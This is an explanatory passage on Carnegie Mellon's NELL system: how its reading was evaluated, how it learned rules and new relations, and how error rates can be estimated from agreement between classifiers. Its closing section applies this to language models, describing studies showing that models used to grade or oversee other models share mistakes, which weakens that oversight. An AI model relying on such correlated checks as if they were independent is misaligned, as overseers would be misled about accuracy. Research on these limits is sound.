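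Suppose a list has five answers, and those at ranks 1, 2 and 4 are correct. At rank 1, one out of one is correct, which gives 1. At rank 2, two out of two are correct, which also gives 1. At rank 4, three out of four are correct, which gives 0.75. These three numbers average 0.92. If the correct answers were at ranks 2, 4 and 5, the numbers would be 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, which average 0.53. Both lists are 60% correct, but the first is more useful because someone who trusts only the top answers will make fewer mistakes.

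Mean average precision is the average of these scores over all the predicates. NELL's mean average precision rose from 0.30 "initially" to 0.55, according to Carnegie Mellon University. It isn't clear whether "initially" refers to the earliest version tested or to the start of the contract in 2012.

The score depends on the order of the answers, so a score of 0.55 does not mean that 55% of them were correct. A long list with 55% correct answers in random order would score about 0.55, but so could a list with fewer correct answers if more of them were near the top. Under the formula above, ten correct answers followed by 990 wrong ones would score a perfect 1. Some other versions of the formula also lower the score for correct answers that the reader misses, and the team does not specify which version it used.

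The average also hides large differences between predicates. Mitchell and colleagues report that more than 95% of NELL's top 1,000 answers were correct for rivers, body parts and physiological conditions, but well under half were correct for the relation that links countries to their capitals. NELL may have read poorly about capitals, but the world has only about 200 countries, so even a perfect reader asked for 1,000 pairs would soon run out of correct ones unless it counted former capitals and alternative names.

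In the 2014 evaluation, the team also measured plain precision at the top of the lists. For the most recent version of NELL, 85% of the top ten answers and 84% of the top 25 were correct. The first figure is based on 310 answers, so its margin of error is about four percentage points. NELL's best guesses were therefore quite reliable by then, though its average precision over the longer lists was much lower.

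This measure did not rise steadily. The version from iteration 166 did better than those from iterations 261 to 731. Mitchell and colleagues think the early burst of human feedback was the likely cause. NELL needed more than 565 further iterations to get back to the level it had reached in 2010 with a lot of human help.

### Falling precision and a rising score

In the 2010 run, the precision of NELL's beliefs fell from 90% to 57% within 66 iterations. This is compatible with the rise in average precision in the retrospective test, because the 2010 figures cover only the beliefs that NELL had newly accepted in each period. Once it had accepted an easy fact, that fact could not count again, so later samples contained more of the difficult ones. In the retrospective test, every version could give the easy answers again.

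An invented example shows how both trends can occur together. Suppose a collection of pages contains 1,000 easy facts and 1,000 hard ones. The first reader gets 90% of the easy facts and 40% of the hard ones right, and a second, better reader gets 95% and 60% right. If the first reader has already covered the easy facts, the second will add only hard ones, and the precision of new beliefs will fall from 90% to 60%. But if both read the whole collection, the first is right 65% of the time and the second 77.5%.

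The two measurements also weight the predicates differently. The 2010 samples came from all promoted beliefs, so a category with thousands of false members, such as card games, could lower the overall estimate. In the retrospective test, each of the 31 predicates counts equally, however many members NELL has found for it.

The results are therefore compatible, but the 2010 figures end at iteration 66 and the retrospective test starts at iteration 166, after people had removed many errors. Mitchell and colleagues do not report a retrospective test of the first 66 iterations. NELL's reading may have worsened during those iterations, or it may have stayed the same while the remaining facts became harder.

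### Other possible causes of the rise

People kept changing the program while NELL was learning. Giménez-García and colleagues list many of the changes. For example, a new inference module replaced the Rule Learner, and in 2013 the team split CPL, which had handled both categories and relations, into two programs. Carnegie Mellon University also lists the modules OpenEval and Learned Embeddings. According to Mitchell and colleagues, Learned Embeddings made NELL better at extracting new members of categories and relations. That improvement came from a module people had designed, although it trained on NELL's beliefs.

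The retrospective test deals with part of this problem. The team seems to have trained the same software on each of the ten knowledge bases in 2014, though the published descriptions don't say so outright. If it did, the 2010 version also had the benefit of OpenEval, so the module can't directly explain why later versions scored higher. It can still explain some of the difference indirectly, because OpenEval had helped to fill the later knowledge bases, and a reader that trains on better beliefs should make fewer mistakes.

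Human feedback raises a similar problem, since a later version could score higher simply because people had told it which of its answers were wrong. The team therefore left out any answer that had ever received feedback. Nearly all the feedback marked errors, so leaving out these answers probably also made the early versions look better by removing errors from their lists. In this respect, the test may understate the improvement.

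But people's corrections also affected answers they had never judged. If someone tells NELL that "persistent cookies" are not baked goods, the module that uses spelling may also stop accepting other phrases that end in "cookies". The high precision at iteration 166 suggests that such effects were considerable, because the team had excluded every answer with direct feedback and still thought that feedback had raised the result. Later versions had received more corrections than earlier ones, so this effect could account for some of the rise.

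The test material also changed for the last two versions. The team tested the first ten versions on the web as of November 2014, but tested the November 2015 and November 2016 versions on the web of their own dates. The ClueWeb09 pages stayed the same, but SEAL and OpenEval also searched the live web, where pages appear and disappear. A higher score in 2016 could partly reflect pages that were easier to read. The software may also have changed between these evaluations, since the team added Learned Embeddings after the first one. The larger page collection of 2017 came after the last test, so it cannot have affected the scores.

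The comparison between the ten versions in 2014 is therefore more trustworthy, and it also showed a gradual improvement in mean average precision. The final score of 0.55 depends on the later, less controlled tests. In tutorial slides from June 2019, nine months after NELL stopped, Mitchell and colleagues still showed a curve of reading skill that ended in 2016.

It is also unclear how much of the score reflects reading rather than memory. The team described the answers it judged as "novel", but seems to have meant only that people had never given feedback on them. An answer could apparently already be in the knowledge base on which that version of NELL had trained. If the knowledge base already listed the Danube as a river, NELL could learn from that example and then rank the Danube near the top of its list. To rule this out, the team would have had to hide some correct beliefs during training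 and check whether NELL could find them again.

The 31 predicates are a small part of the ontology, which had 754 by 2017, but chance alone probably cannot explain the whole rise. If the change in average precision had a standard deviation of 0.3 across predicates, which would be a wide spread, the mean change over 31 predicates would have a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{31}$, or about 0.05. The reported rise of 0.25 is nearly five times as large. This calculation assumes that the team's choice of predicates did not favour the ones that improved.

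The result may not apply to the rest of the ontology. According to the 2018 article, all 31 predicates came from NELL's initial ontology, so the test did not cover predicates NELL acquired later. Relations made up 42% of the sample but 61% of the 2017 ontology, and at least one module, Learned Embeddings, was less accurate for most relations than for categories.

Mitchell and colleagues report no control run without self-training, which is the most important gap in their evidence. The team could have started two copies of NELL from the same knowledge base and given both the same new modules, web pages and human corrections. One copy would have retrained on its own beliefs, while the other trained only on the seed examples and human labels. The difference in how well the two copies then read would have shown how much NELL gained from its own output. The test the team did run is good evidence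 that the later knowledge bases were better for training a reader than the earlier ones, but both NELL and its developers had helped to improve them.

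## How far could NELL add to its own rules and vocabulary?

People wrote NELL's first constraints and chose its first predicates, but NELL could add to both. It learned inference rules from its own beliefs and proposed new relations to read about. People usually had to approve these rules and relations, at least at first.

### Rules from the knowledge base

The Rule Learner of 2010 looked for if-then rules that fitted the beliefs already in NELL's knowledge base. One rule Carlson and colleagues list is that if a team has won the Stanley Cup, it plays in the National Hockey League, with probability 0.91. Another is that if a US city is the capital of a state, it is located in that state, with probability 0.88.

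The program was a variant of FOIL, an older algorithm for learning rules from examples. *Random Walk Inference and Learning in A Large Scale Knowledge Base* (Lao, Mitchell and Cohen, 2011) explains how it worked. To learn which league an athlete plays in, it started from a known pair, such as the football player Hines Ward and the NFL, and looked for a chain of relations connecting them. Ward played for the Steelers and the Steelers played in the NFL, which suggested the general rule that athletes play in their team's league. It could then narrow the rule by adding conditions or by replacing a variable with a particular name. It favored changes that kept many correct pairs and excluded wrong ones. Once it had a rule, it set aside the pairs the rule covered and searched for another rule to cover the rest.

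This requires wrong pairs as well as correct ones, and NELL had few wrong ones. The program therefore assumed that each athlete plays in at most one league, so if the NFL is right for Ward, every other league is wrong. With this approach, it could learn rules only for relations with a single answer. A company can have offices in many cities, so the program could not learn rules about where companies have offices.

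It estimated the probability of each rule as

$$\hat{P} = \frac{N_+ + 2.5}{N_+ + N_- + 5},$$

where $N_+$ is the number of known cases that fit the rule and $N_-$ is the number that break it. This is the same as adding five imaginary cases, half of which fit, so that a rule with only one or two examples cannot score close to 1.

The false rule that placed every basketball team in the NBA had 35 cases that fit and none that didn't, so the formula gives it a score of 37.5/40, or 0.94. The rule about state capitals is true by definition but scored only 0.88, which is what the formula gives for 16 cases without an exception. The score measures how well a rule fits the facts NELL has collected, and NELL had no other way to tell a rule that is true by definition from one that happened to fit what it had read.

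Carlson and colleagues also list a rule that people rejected. Under this rule, something that is both a media company and a blog is a newspaper in New York with probability 0.62.

Only 12% of the approved rules implied candidate facts that no other rule had implied, and those rules implied an average of 69.5 such facts each. That comes to about seven useful rules and 500 new candidates each time the module ran. By March 2011 NELL had roughly 600 rules.

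### Following paths through the knowledge base

Lao and colleagues proposed a replacement, the Path Ranking Algorithm (PRA), which became NELL's inference module. PRA treats the knowledge base as a network, with entities as points and beliefs about relations as labelled links between them. To predict which league an athlete plays in, for example, it combines evidence from many paths through the network.

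First, it finds useful types of path. A path type is a sequence of relations, such as "plays for team" followed by "team plays in league". With at most three relations in a path, each prediction task had on average 15,376 possible path types. The program kept those that it could follow from at least 1% of the training examples, which left 522, and then those that reached a correct answer at least once, which left 136. A penalty on the number of path types during training reduced this to 63.

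Second, it calculates the chance that a random walk along each path ends at a given target. The walk starts at the athlete and, at each step, chooses at random among the links of the required type. If $P'$ is the path $P$ without its last relation $R$, the chance of reaching entity $e$ from the start $s$ is

$$h_{s,P}(e) = \sum_{e'} h_{s,P'}(e') \cdot \frac{R(e',e)}{|R(e',\cdot)|}.$$

Here $R(e',e)$ is 1 if a link of type $R$ goes from $e'$ to $e$ and 0 otherwise, and $|R(e',\cdot)|$ is the number of type-$R$ links that leave $e'$.

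Third, it learns a weight for each path by logistic regression, which NELL's spelling classifier also used. It then multiplies each path's chance by that path's weight.

Lao and colleagues illustrate the second step with two football players. Ward's only team is the Steelers, whose only league is the NFL, so the walk from Ward through his team reaches the NFL with probability 1. Eli Manning plays for the New York Giants, but San Francisco's baseball team is also called the Giants, and NELL had linked the name "Giants" to both the NFL and Major League Baseball (MLB). The walk from Manning therefore reaches each league with probability 0.5.

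Other paths can help to settle the question. One goes from the athlete to all professional athletes and then to their leagues, which measures how common each league is. Another goes from the athlete to his sport, to other players of that sport, and then to their leagues. Suppose that 30% of the athletes in the knowledge base play in the NFL and 40% in MLB, and that 90% of the football players play in the NFL and none in MLB. Suppose also that the three paths have weights of 4, 1 and 3, and that the model adds a constant of −3:

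| | Through the team (weight 4) | Through all athletes (weight 1) | Through the sport (weight 3) | Sum with constant | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, NFL | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 98% |
| Manning, NFL | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Manning, MLB | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 | 35% |

The single rule about teams and leagues would have given Manning's two leagues the same probability. With several paths, the program can rank the right league higher even though the knowledge base contains a mix-up between two teams.

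Lao and colleagues tested both methods on NELL's knowledge base at iteration 165, which held about half a million confident beliefs. They paid online workers to judge the new facts that each method inferred, with five workers for each fact. For the eight prediction tasks on which the Rule Learner had found confident rules, the average precision figures were:

| | Top 10 answers | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
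|---|---|---|---|
| Path Ranking Algorithm | 79% | 67% | 62% |
| Rule Learner | 76% | 38% | 7% |

The Rule Learner did about as well as PRA on the top ten answers, but then it ran out of answers, and each missing answer counted as wrong. For the home stadiums of teams, for example, its rules applied to only two teams. PRA could give answers for an average of 6,599 starting points per task. It also worked for relations with several correct answers, which the Rule Learner could not handle, and PRA's precision on eight of those was similar.

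PRA's main advantage was therefore that it could infer far more facts, though many were wrong. The workers may also have been slightly generous. In a sample of 100 facts, they accepted 64 and one of the researchers accepted 60, but their judgements matched on only 74.

Some paths gave little more than informed guesses. For the relation between athletes and their teams, the path with the highest weight went from the athlete to his league, to other players in that league, and then to their teams. This favours teams with the most players in the knowledge base. Only 40% of PRA's top ten answers for this relation were correct, though always choosing the most common team would have been right 7% of the time.

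### Adding verbs to the network

PRA cannot infer a relation between two entities if no path joins them. *Improving Learning and Inference in a Large Knowledge-base using Latent Syntactic Cues* (Gardner, Talukdar and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of the baseball player Alex Rodriguez and the World Series. NELL's beliefs did not connect them, but web text contained the statement that Rodriguez "plays for" the New York Yankees, and adding a link for that verb would complete a path. The researchers collected 600 million combinations of subject, verb and object from web pages and added those that linked entities in the knowledge base.

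Adding the raw verbs made PRA worse, lowering its F1 score over 15 NELL relations from 0.468 to 0.405. For the relation between cities and rivers, the verbs raised the number of possible path types from 908 to 73,820, and most of them were too rare to learn from. The program treated "flows through" and "runs through" as unrelated, so training examples with one didn't help it with test cases that used the other. When the researchers gave verbs with similar uses shared labels, overall F1 rose to 0.570. The score for cities and rivers went from 0.05 to 0.31, but the score for which teams play each other fell from 0.47 to 0.21.

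Fixed groups still forced each verb to one side or the other of a boundary. A year later, Gardner, Talukdar and colleagues (2014), in *Incorporating Vector Space Similarity in Random Walk Inference over Knowledge Bases*, instead let the walk follow any verb with a similar meaning. They represented each verb as a vector $v$. If the path calls for the link type $\pi$, the walk chooses link type $e$ with a probability proportional to

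$$\exp\bigl(\beta\; v(e) \cdot v(\pi)\bigr),$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly it prefers close matches. For illustration, the researchers give "flows through" the vector (0.2, −0.1, 0.9) and "runs through" the vector (0.1, −0.3, 0.8). The product of the first vector with itself is 0.86, and its product with the second is 0.77. If a path calls for "flows through", both links are available and $\beta$ is 10, the walk follows "flows through" about 71% of the time and "runs through" about 29%, leaving aside a small chance that it starts again.

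This raised mean average precision on ten NELL relations to 0.154, from 0.098 without verbs and 0.140 with grouped verbs. The scores are low mainly because many of the test facts could not be inferred from the network. The program gave no answer to about 30% of the questions.

The random walks turned out to be unnecessary. In *Efficient and Expressive Knowledge Base Completion Using Subgraph Feature Extraction*, Gardner and Mitchell (2015) replaced each probability with a yes or no for whether the path existed, and found no significant loss. A simpler program built on this result took about a tenth of the time and scored 0.528, against 0.362 for PRA and 0.432 for the version with verb vectors. These scores are much higher than those from 2014 because the programs now had to rank prepared pairs, some correct and some wrong, instead of finding the answers themselves.

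For all ten relations, the most useful clue in the new program was whether web text connected the two names by any verb at all. If a verb connects a city and a country, the city is probably in that country. The best method for inferring facts that NELL had not read therefore relied heavily on reading. Gardner and Mitchell point out that this clue is much weaker for two people, who can be related in many ways.

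Other researchers also used NELL's data to study link prediction, the task of filling in missing links between entities. In 2017, Wenhan Xiong, Thien Hoang and William Yang Wang used data from NELL's 995th iteration to make NELL-995, which became a standard test set. Tara Safavi and Danai Koutra objected in 2020 that many of its facts were nonsensical or too general to make it a meaningful test.

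### The two effects of a learned rule

NELL used each learned rule both to infer new facts and to constrain the modules that did the reading. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that any never-ending learner be able to learn constraints this way, since NELL depended so much on them.

A wrong rule could do harm through both effects. If people had approved the rule about blogs, NELL could have placed media blogs from around the world in New York and then trained its text patterns on those pairs. And when the text-pattern module correctly read that a blog was based in Chicago, the rule would have counted against that answer.

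The rule's own conclusions could also have raised its score. With eight cases that fit the rule and four that don't, the Rule Learner's formula gives a probability of 0.62. Suppose that 20 of the rule's conclusions then become beliefs, with weak support from another module. If the Rule Learner counts them as evidence the next time it runs, the score rises to 30.5/37, or 0.82, although the rule is no better than before. Neither Carlson and colleagues nor Lao and colleagues describe a safeguard against this, apart from human review.

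Human review was practical in 2010, when people could check about 67 proposed rules in a few minutes. By 2018 NELL had learned hundreds of thousands of rules, and Mitchell and colleagues do not mention people checking them. Checking 200,000 rules at the 2010 pace would have taken about 3,000 sessions. PRA made each rule less dangerous, since it could give a bad path a low weight and other paths could outweigh it. But it learned those weights from NELL's beliefs, so it could not correct a mistake that was common in the knowledge base.

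### New relations

NELL could also run out of things to learn within its ontology. It had found most countries within a few hundred iterations. It also could not store facts that its ontology had no relation for, such as which foods animals eat, however often it read them. The team therefore wrote OntExt, a program that looks for relations that appear often in web text but are missing from the ontology. *Discovering Relations between Noun Categories* (Mohamed, Hruschka and Mitchell, 2011) reports a test of OntExt on 122 categories with about 22,000 known members.

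OntExt takes two categories at a time, such as drugs and diseases, and collects sentences that mention a known member of each. The words between the two names form a context, such as "can cure". The program drops contexts that occur in fewer than five sentences or with fewer than three different members of either category. The second condition removes some false matches caused by ambiguous names. For example, "engulfed in" can appear to link vehicles to sports teams, because many kinds of vehicle are "engulfed in flames" and the Calgary Flames are a hockey team, but no other team name follows "engulfed in".

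It then groups contexts that tend to connect the same pairs. If web pages state both that the drug Vioxx "can cure" arthritis and that it "is a treatment for" arthritis, this is evidence that the two contexts mean much the same. For contexts $i$ and $j$, OntExt calculates

$$M_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_k n_{ik}} \cdot \frac{N}{N_i},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of pairs that occur with both contexts, $N$ is the total number of contexts, and $N_i$ is the number of contexts that share at least one pair with $i$. The second fraction gives more weight to specific contexts than to vague ones that occur with almost everything. A standard clustering method then sorts the contexts into five groups, a number the researchers chose by trial and error.

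For drugs and diseases, OntExt put "to treat" and "for treatment of" in one group and "can cause" and "can lead to" in another, separating two relations that hold between the same kinds of things. It proposed each group as a new relation, with its contexts and up to 50 pairs as seed examples, so people did not have to write the usual dozen examples.

OntExt proposed 781 relations in this experiment. The researchers judged 252 of them and found 115 valid, or 46%. The valid ones included rivers flowing through cities and bacteria causing diseases. Many of the invalid ones came from errors or ambiguities in NELL's categories, whose members were only 78% correct. For example, NELL had classified "pig" and "rabbit" as condiments, so OntExt proposed a relation for condiments that wear clothing. It also proposed a baking relation between baked goods and magazines, because *Time* and *People* are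 magazines and recipes mention baking time. Other invalid relations, such as a newspaper "reporting that" a company, were not complete facts.

A false relation could do more damage than a single false belief, because NELL would keep looking for examples of it in every iteration. The last step was therefore to filter the proposals. The researchers trained a classifier on the relations they had judged, using features such as how ambiguous the seed examples were and whether one common word dominated them. Of the relations it accepted, 72% were valid, and it accepted 72% of all the valid ones. At that rate, it would accept about 257 valid relations and 102 invalid ones from all 781 proposals. People still made the final selection before anything entered the ontology.

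By 2018, OntExt had added 62 relations to NELL, including which athletes injured which body parts and which clothes go together. NELL found thousands of examples of clothes that go together, such as a tuxedo jacket and a tie. Each new relation gave NELL new functions to learn, because four modules learned to read it and PRA searched for rules about it. The 62 relations therefore account for about 250 reading functions, or roughly 6% of NELL's 4,100 learning tasks.

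NELL's ontology grew from 55 relations in the first paper to 461. OntExt contributed about 15% of the increase, and people presumably supplied most of the rest. OntExt could only connect categories that already existed. Mohamed and colleagues left the discovery of new categories to future work, and Mitchell and colleagues still listed it as a direction for research seven years later.

### 86,000 proposals

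A second program, VerbKB (Wijaya, 2016), worked on a much larger scale. It was based on the idea that verbs already name most of the relations people write about. Because the same verb can name several relations, Wijaya combined each verb with the categories of its subject and object, so a person playing a musical instrument and a person playing a game count as different relations. VerbKB grouped verbs with similar meanings, with help from WordNet and a thesaurus, both compiled by people. It proposed the groups that matched no existing NELL relation as new ones.

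Mitchell and colleagues' article gives a group of eight verbs, including "have", "suffer", "survive" and "endure", that take a person as subject and a disease as object. Together they suggest a relation between people and the diseases they have. VerbKB covered 65,000 verbs, counting combinations with prepositions separately, and these made up 98% of verb uses in its web text. But the meanings it could distinguish depended on NELL's categories, and mistakes in those categories could produce odd results. Wijaya found "marry" with a person as subject and an animal as object, and with a location as subject.

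The 2018 article reports that VerbKB had proposed 86,000 groups as new relations, 58,000 of which contained more than one verb. Wijaya's thesis gives a total of 215,106 groups. Some of those matched relations NELL already had, but neither source explains the difference in full.

By 2018, NELL was still not using these proposals routinely because its hardware and software could not handle so many. With four reading functions each, 86,000 relations would have needed 344,000 new functions, more than 80 times the number of tasks NELL already had. The team was looking for ways to scale up the program and to choose among the proposals. One idea was to ask NELL's Twitter followers which relations would be most interesting to learn. The team was optimistic that VerbKB would greatly extend what NELL could learn, but NELL stopped a few months after the article appeared.

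### Who decided what to learn next

People also decided when NELL should attempt harder tasks. According to Mitchell and colleagues, it spent its first six months only sorting noun phrases into categories and pairs of noun phrases into relations. The team then introduced the searches for rules and new relations together. Carlson and colleagues, however, describe the Rule Learner as already running during the first 67 days. In both accounts, people chose the tasks and wrote the programs for them.

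The order made sense because the later tasks needed the results of the earlier ones. OntExt could not look for relations between drugs and diseases until NELL knew some drugs and diseases. Lao and colleagues trained PRA only for relations with more than 100 known examples, and the prototype's spelling classifier also had a minimum. Such minimums automatically created a limited order, since a category could reach the next stage without anyone deciding that it should. But people had set the minimums and chosen the next stage.

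Within each stage, the prototype trained every function on every iteration, regardless of how much that function had left to learn, rather than choosing the task most likely to be useful. Carlson and colleagues described the ability to choose what to learn next as important for lifelong learning. In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues still considered it an open question how a learner could develop a useful order of tasks for itself.

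## Can a learner tell how accurate it is without an answer key?

The team measured how well NELL read by having people judge about 11,000 of its answers. NELL could not do this itself. Mitchell and colleagues write that an autonomous learner "can never truly perceive whether it is correct" and can at best detect that it is consistent. Suppose NELL infers from a rule that an athlete plays in a certain league, and one of its text patterns then extracts the same claim from a web page. NELL would find the same match whether both results were right or both were wrong in the same way.

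NELL's coupling constraints rewarded consistency, so its design depended on when a learner that becomes more consistent also becomes more correct. Mitchell and colleagues considered this an open question. The project's 2014 paper *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, by Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, gave a partial answer. It showed that, under certain assumptions, a program can calculate how often its classifiers are wrong just by counting how often they agree.

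### From agreement rates to error rates

Take two classifiers that each decide whether a noun phrase names a city. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be their error rates, and let $e_{12}$ be the chance that both are wrong about the same phrase. Since the answer is yes or no, the classifiers agree when both are wrong or both are right. The chance that both are right is $1 - e_1 - e_2 + e_{12}$, where the last term adds back the overlap that the two subtractions count twice. The agreement rate is therefore

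$$a_{12} = 1 - e_1 - e_2 + 2e_{12}.$$

NELL could measure $a_{12}$ by running both classifiers on unlabelled phrases, but the right-hand side contains three unknown numbers. If the errors are independent, then $e_{12} = e_1 e_2$, and the equation becomes

$$2a_{12} - 1 = (1 - 2e_1)(1 - 2e_2).$$

Each factor measures how far a classifier is from guessing. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that tosses a coin. There are still two unknowns and only one equation, but a third classifier brings the total to three unknowns and three equations. Multiplying the two equations that involve classifier 1 and dividing by the one that doesn't gives

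$$e_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}}\right).$$

For example, suppose three classifiers have error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If their errors are independent, classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of phrases, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. A program that knows only these three percentages can calculate

$$e_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24}}\right) = \frac{1 - 0.8}{2} = 0.1,$$

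and it can recover the other two error rates in the same way.

The square root also has a negative value, which gives error rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Classifiers with these error rates would agree exactly as often as classifiers with error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The method therefore has to assume that every classifier does better than chance, which no one can check from the agreement rates.

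### When classifiers share a mistake

Now suppose that all three classifiers are wrong about a certain 10% of phrases, perhaps because they all learned from the same false belief. On the other 90%, they make independent errors at the old rates. Their agreement rates rise to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8%, and the formula gives these estimates:

| | True error rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 19% | 9.6% |
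| Classifier 2 | 28% | 17.1% |
| Classifier 3 | 37% | 26.0% |

The estimated error rates are 9 to 11 percentage points too low. They are lower than the 10%, 20% and 30% that the formula gave before, although all three classifiers have become worse. The formula counts the shared mistakes as agreement, and so as evidence of accuracy. Nothing in the output looks suspicious, and adding more unlabelled phrases would make the estimates more precise without correcting them.

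The result is different if only two classifiers share their mistakes. Suppose the error rates are again 10%, 20% and 30%, but classifier 2 is wrong whenever classifier 1 is. These two now agree on 90% of phrases. The formula gives classifier 1 an error rate of −1.6%, which is impossible and so at least shows that an assumption has failed. It gives classifier 2 an error rate of 11.3% and raises the estimate for classifier 3 to 34.5%. Classifier 3, the only one with independent errors, looks worse than it is because it disagrees with the other two.

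NELL's modules could share mistakes in this way, as when both the text patterns and the spelling classifier accepted "persistent cookies" as baked goods.

### Weakening the independence assumption

Platanios and colleagues therefore looked for a method that would tolerate some dependence. Four classifiers have 15 error rates between them: one for each classifier, and one for each group of two, three or four that could all be wrong together. Only groups of two or more have agreement rates, so there are 11 equations for 15 unknowns, and infinitely many sets of error rates fit the data. From these, the method picks the set that comes closest to independence, by minimizing

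$$\sum_{|A| \ge 2} \Bigl(e_A - \prod_{i \in A} e_i\Bigr)^2,$$

where $e_A$ is the chance that all the classifiers in group $A$ are wrong about the same phrase. It still requires every classifier to have an error rate below 50%.

This would not help with the 10% of shared mistakes in the first example. With three classifiers, the error rates of 9.6%, 17.1% and 26.0% already fit the data without any dependence, so the method would produce the same estimates again. Four classifiers have six pairwise agreement rates but only four individual error rates, so the assumption of independence may not fit the data, and the size of the misfit is evidence of how much the errors overlap. Even then, the estimates can be completely wrong. If all four classifiers always gave the same answer, the method would estimate that they never made a mistake.

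The researchers tested the method on 15 NELL categories, including rivers, fish and vegetables, with about 20,000 labelled phrases in each. They used four logistic regression classifiers, based on a phrase's spelling, the adjectives used with it, the verbs used with it, and the surrounding words. The method was given only the classifiers' answers, and the researchers used the labels to check its estimates.

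They also tried it on brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of a novel. There, each classifier had to decide which of two 40-second passages matched a 40-second recording of brain activity. The table gives the average gap between the estimated and true error rates:

| | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| NELL, three classifiers, errors assumed independent | 2.8 |
| NELL, four classifiers, some dependence allowed | 0.5 |
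| The same, with only 50 phrases per category | 0.8 |
| Brain scans, four classifiers, some dependence allowed | 11.0 |
| Brain scans, eight classifiers, some dependence allowed | 4.4 |

On NELL's categories, the average gap between estimated and actual error rates was well below one percentage point, and the method ranked the four classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. The version that assumed the classifiers made errors independently produced some impossible error rates. This is unsurprising because pairs of classifiers were wrong together roughly nine times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, even though the team had tried to give NELL classifiers that made different mistakes.

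The error rate in these tests counts false positives and false negatives equally, so a useless classifier can have a low error rate when a category is rare. If 5% of phrases name birds, a classifier that rejects every phrase has an error rate of only 5%.

### Evidence from other categories

NELL learned hundreds of categories at once, but the 2014 method handled each one separately. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data: A Bayesian Approach* (Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell, 2016) treated the correct labels as hidden variables and estimated them together with the error rates. Its model could also group categories in which the classifiers behaved alike, so that evidence from one category improved the estimates for another. The estimates were again within a few percentage points of the true accuracy.

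*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data: A Probabilistic Logic Approach* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) describes a third version, which added the ontology's constraints. It expressed them as rules in probabilistic soft logic, which Pujara and colleagues had used to clean NELL's knowledge base.

Suppose the program's confidence that Pittsburgh is a city is 0.9, and a classifier gives Pittsburgh a score of 0.8 for bird. Under the mutual exclusion rule, the classifier's error rate should be at least 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. If the current estimate of that rate is 0.2, the program can reduce the penalty by raising the estimate or by lowering its confidence that Pittsburgh is a city. The same error rate appears in the rules for every other phrase the classifier has scored, so one conflict barely changes the estimate, but thousands can change it a lot.

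This version was tested on six of NELL's own classifiers and 553,940 noun phrases. One test used seven mutually exclusive categories, such as bird, city and lake, and the other used 11 categories with a mixture of constraints. In this table, the gaps are totals over the six classifiers, so they are not comparable with the averages from 2014:

| | Total gap in error rates, 7 categories | 11 categories | Total gap in ranks, 7 categories | 11 categories |
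|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.238 | 0.303 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| 2014 method | 0.260 | 0.350 | 11.4 | 11.1 |
| Logic with constraints | 0.152 | 0.180 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

The constraints clearly helped. But the 2014 method did surprisingly badly, given that ranking six classifiers at random would produce a total gap of about 11.7 on average. One likely reason is that the 2014 method could not handle missing answers, and some of NELL's classifiers gave no answer for many of the phrases.

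The simple baseline in the first row treats the majority's answer as correct and counts how often each classifier disagrees with it. When Platanios and colleagues repeated the 2014 experiment on 15 categories, this baseline had a total gap of only 0.0047, compared with 0.026 for the 2014 method and 0.0037 for the logic version. The majority must nearly always have been right about those phrases. So the impressive 2014 result came from data on which shared mistakes rarely made the majority wrong, and it is weak evidence of how the method would do on categories such as baked goods, where they did.

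NELL seems never to have used any of these methods. In October 2017, Carnegie Mellon University reported that the team planned to add one, along with a larger component that would direct NELL's learning to where it most needed improvement. In May 2018, a few months before NELL stopped, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that its architecture "does not yet have" such a component. The Knowledge Integrator kept treating agreement between modules as support for a belief, without estimating how reliable those modules were for that belief's category.

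### Do language models make the same mistakes?

The same question now matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers often give one model a problem several times, or give it to several models, and trust the most common answer. They also use panels of models to grade other models' work. Without an answer key, agreement may be the only evidence of accuracy they have.

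Agreement alone can't establish anything without some knowledge of how the errors are related. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove this for models that sort items into two classes. Suppose a panel of models labels 30% of a website's comments as toxic. If the models' errors can depend on each other in any way, the true share could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the labels might have no connection with toxicity. Assuming that toxic comments get at least as many toxic votes as harmless ones doesn't help, because both kinds could still get the same number.

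In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions, using answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched about 13% and 33% of the time.

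Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would tend to pick them. But errors of this kind make a majority vote just as unreliable as errors caused by a flaw in shared training data. Kim and colleagues also found that mistakes were more similar among models from the same company and among more accurate models, even those from different companies.

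Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. A standard correction is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

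where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed overlap and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the overlap expected by chance. If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the score is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues extended this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to take account of each model's confidence. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

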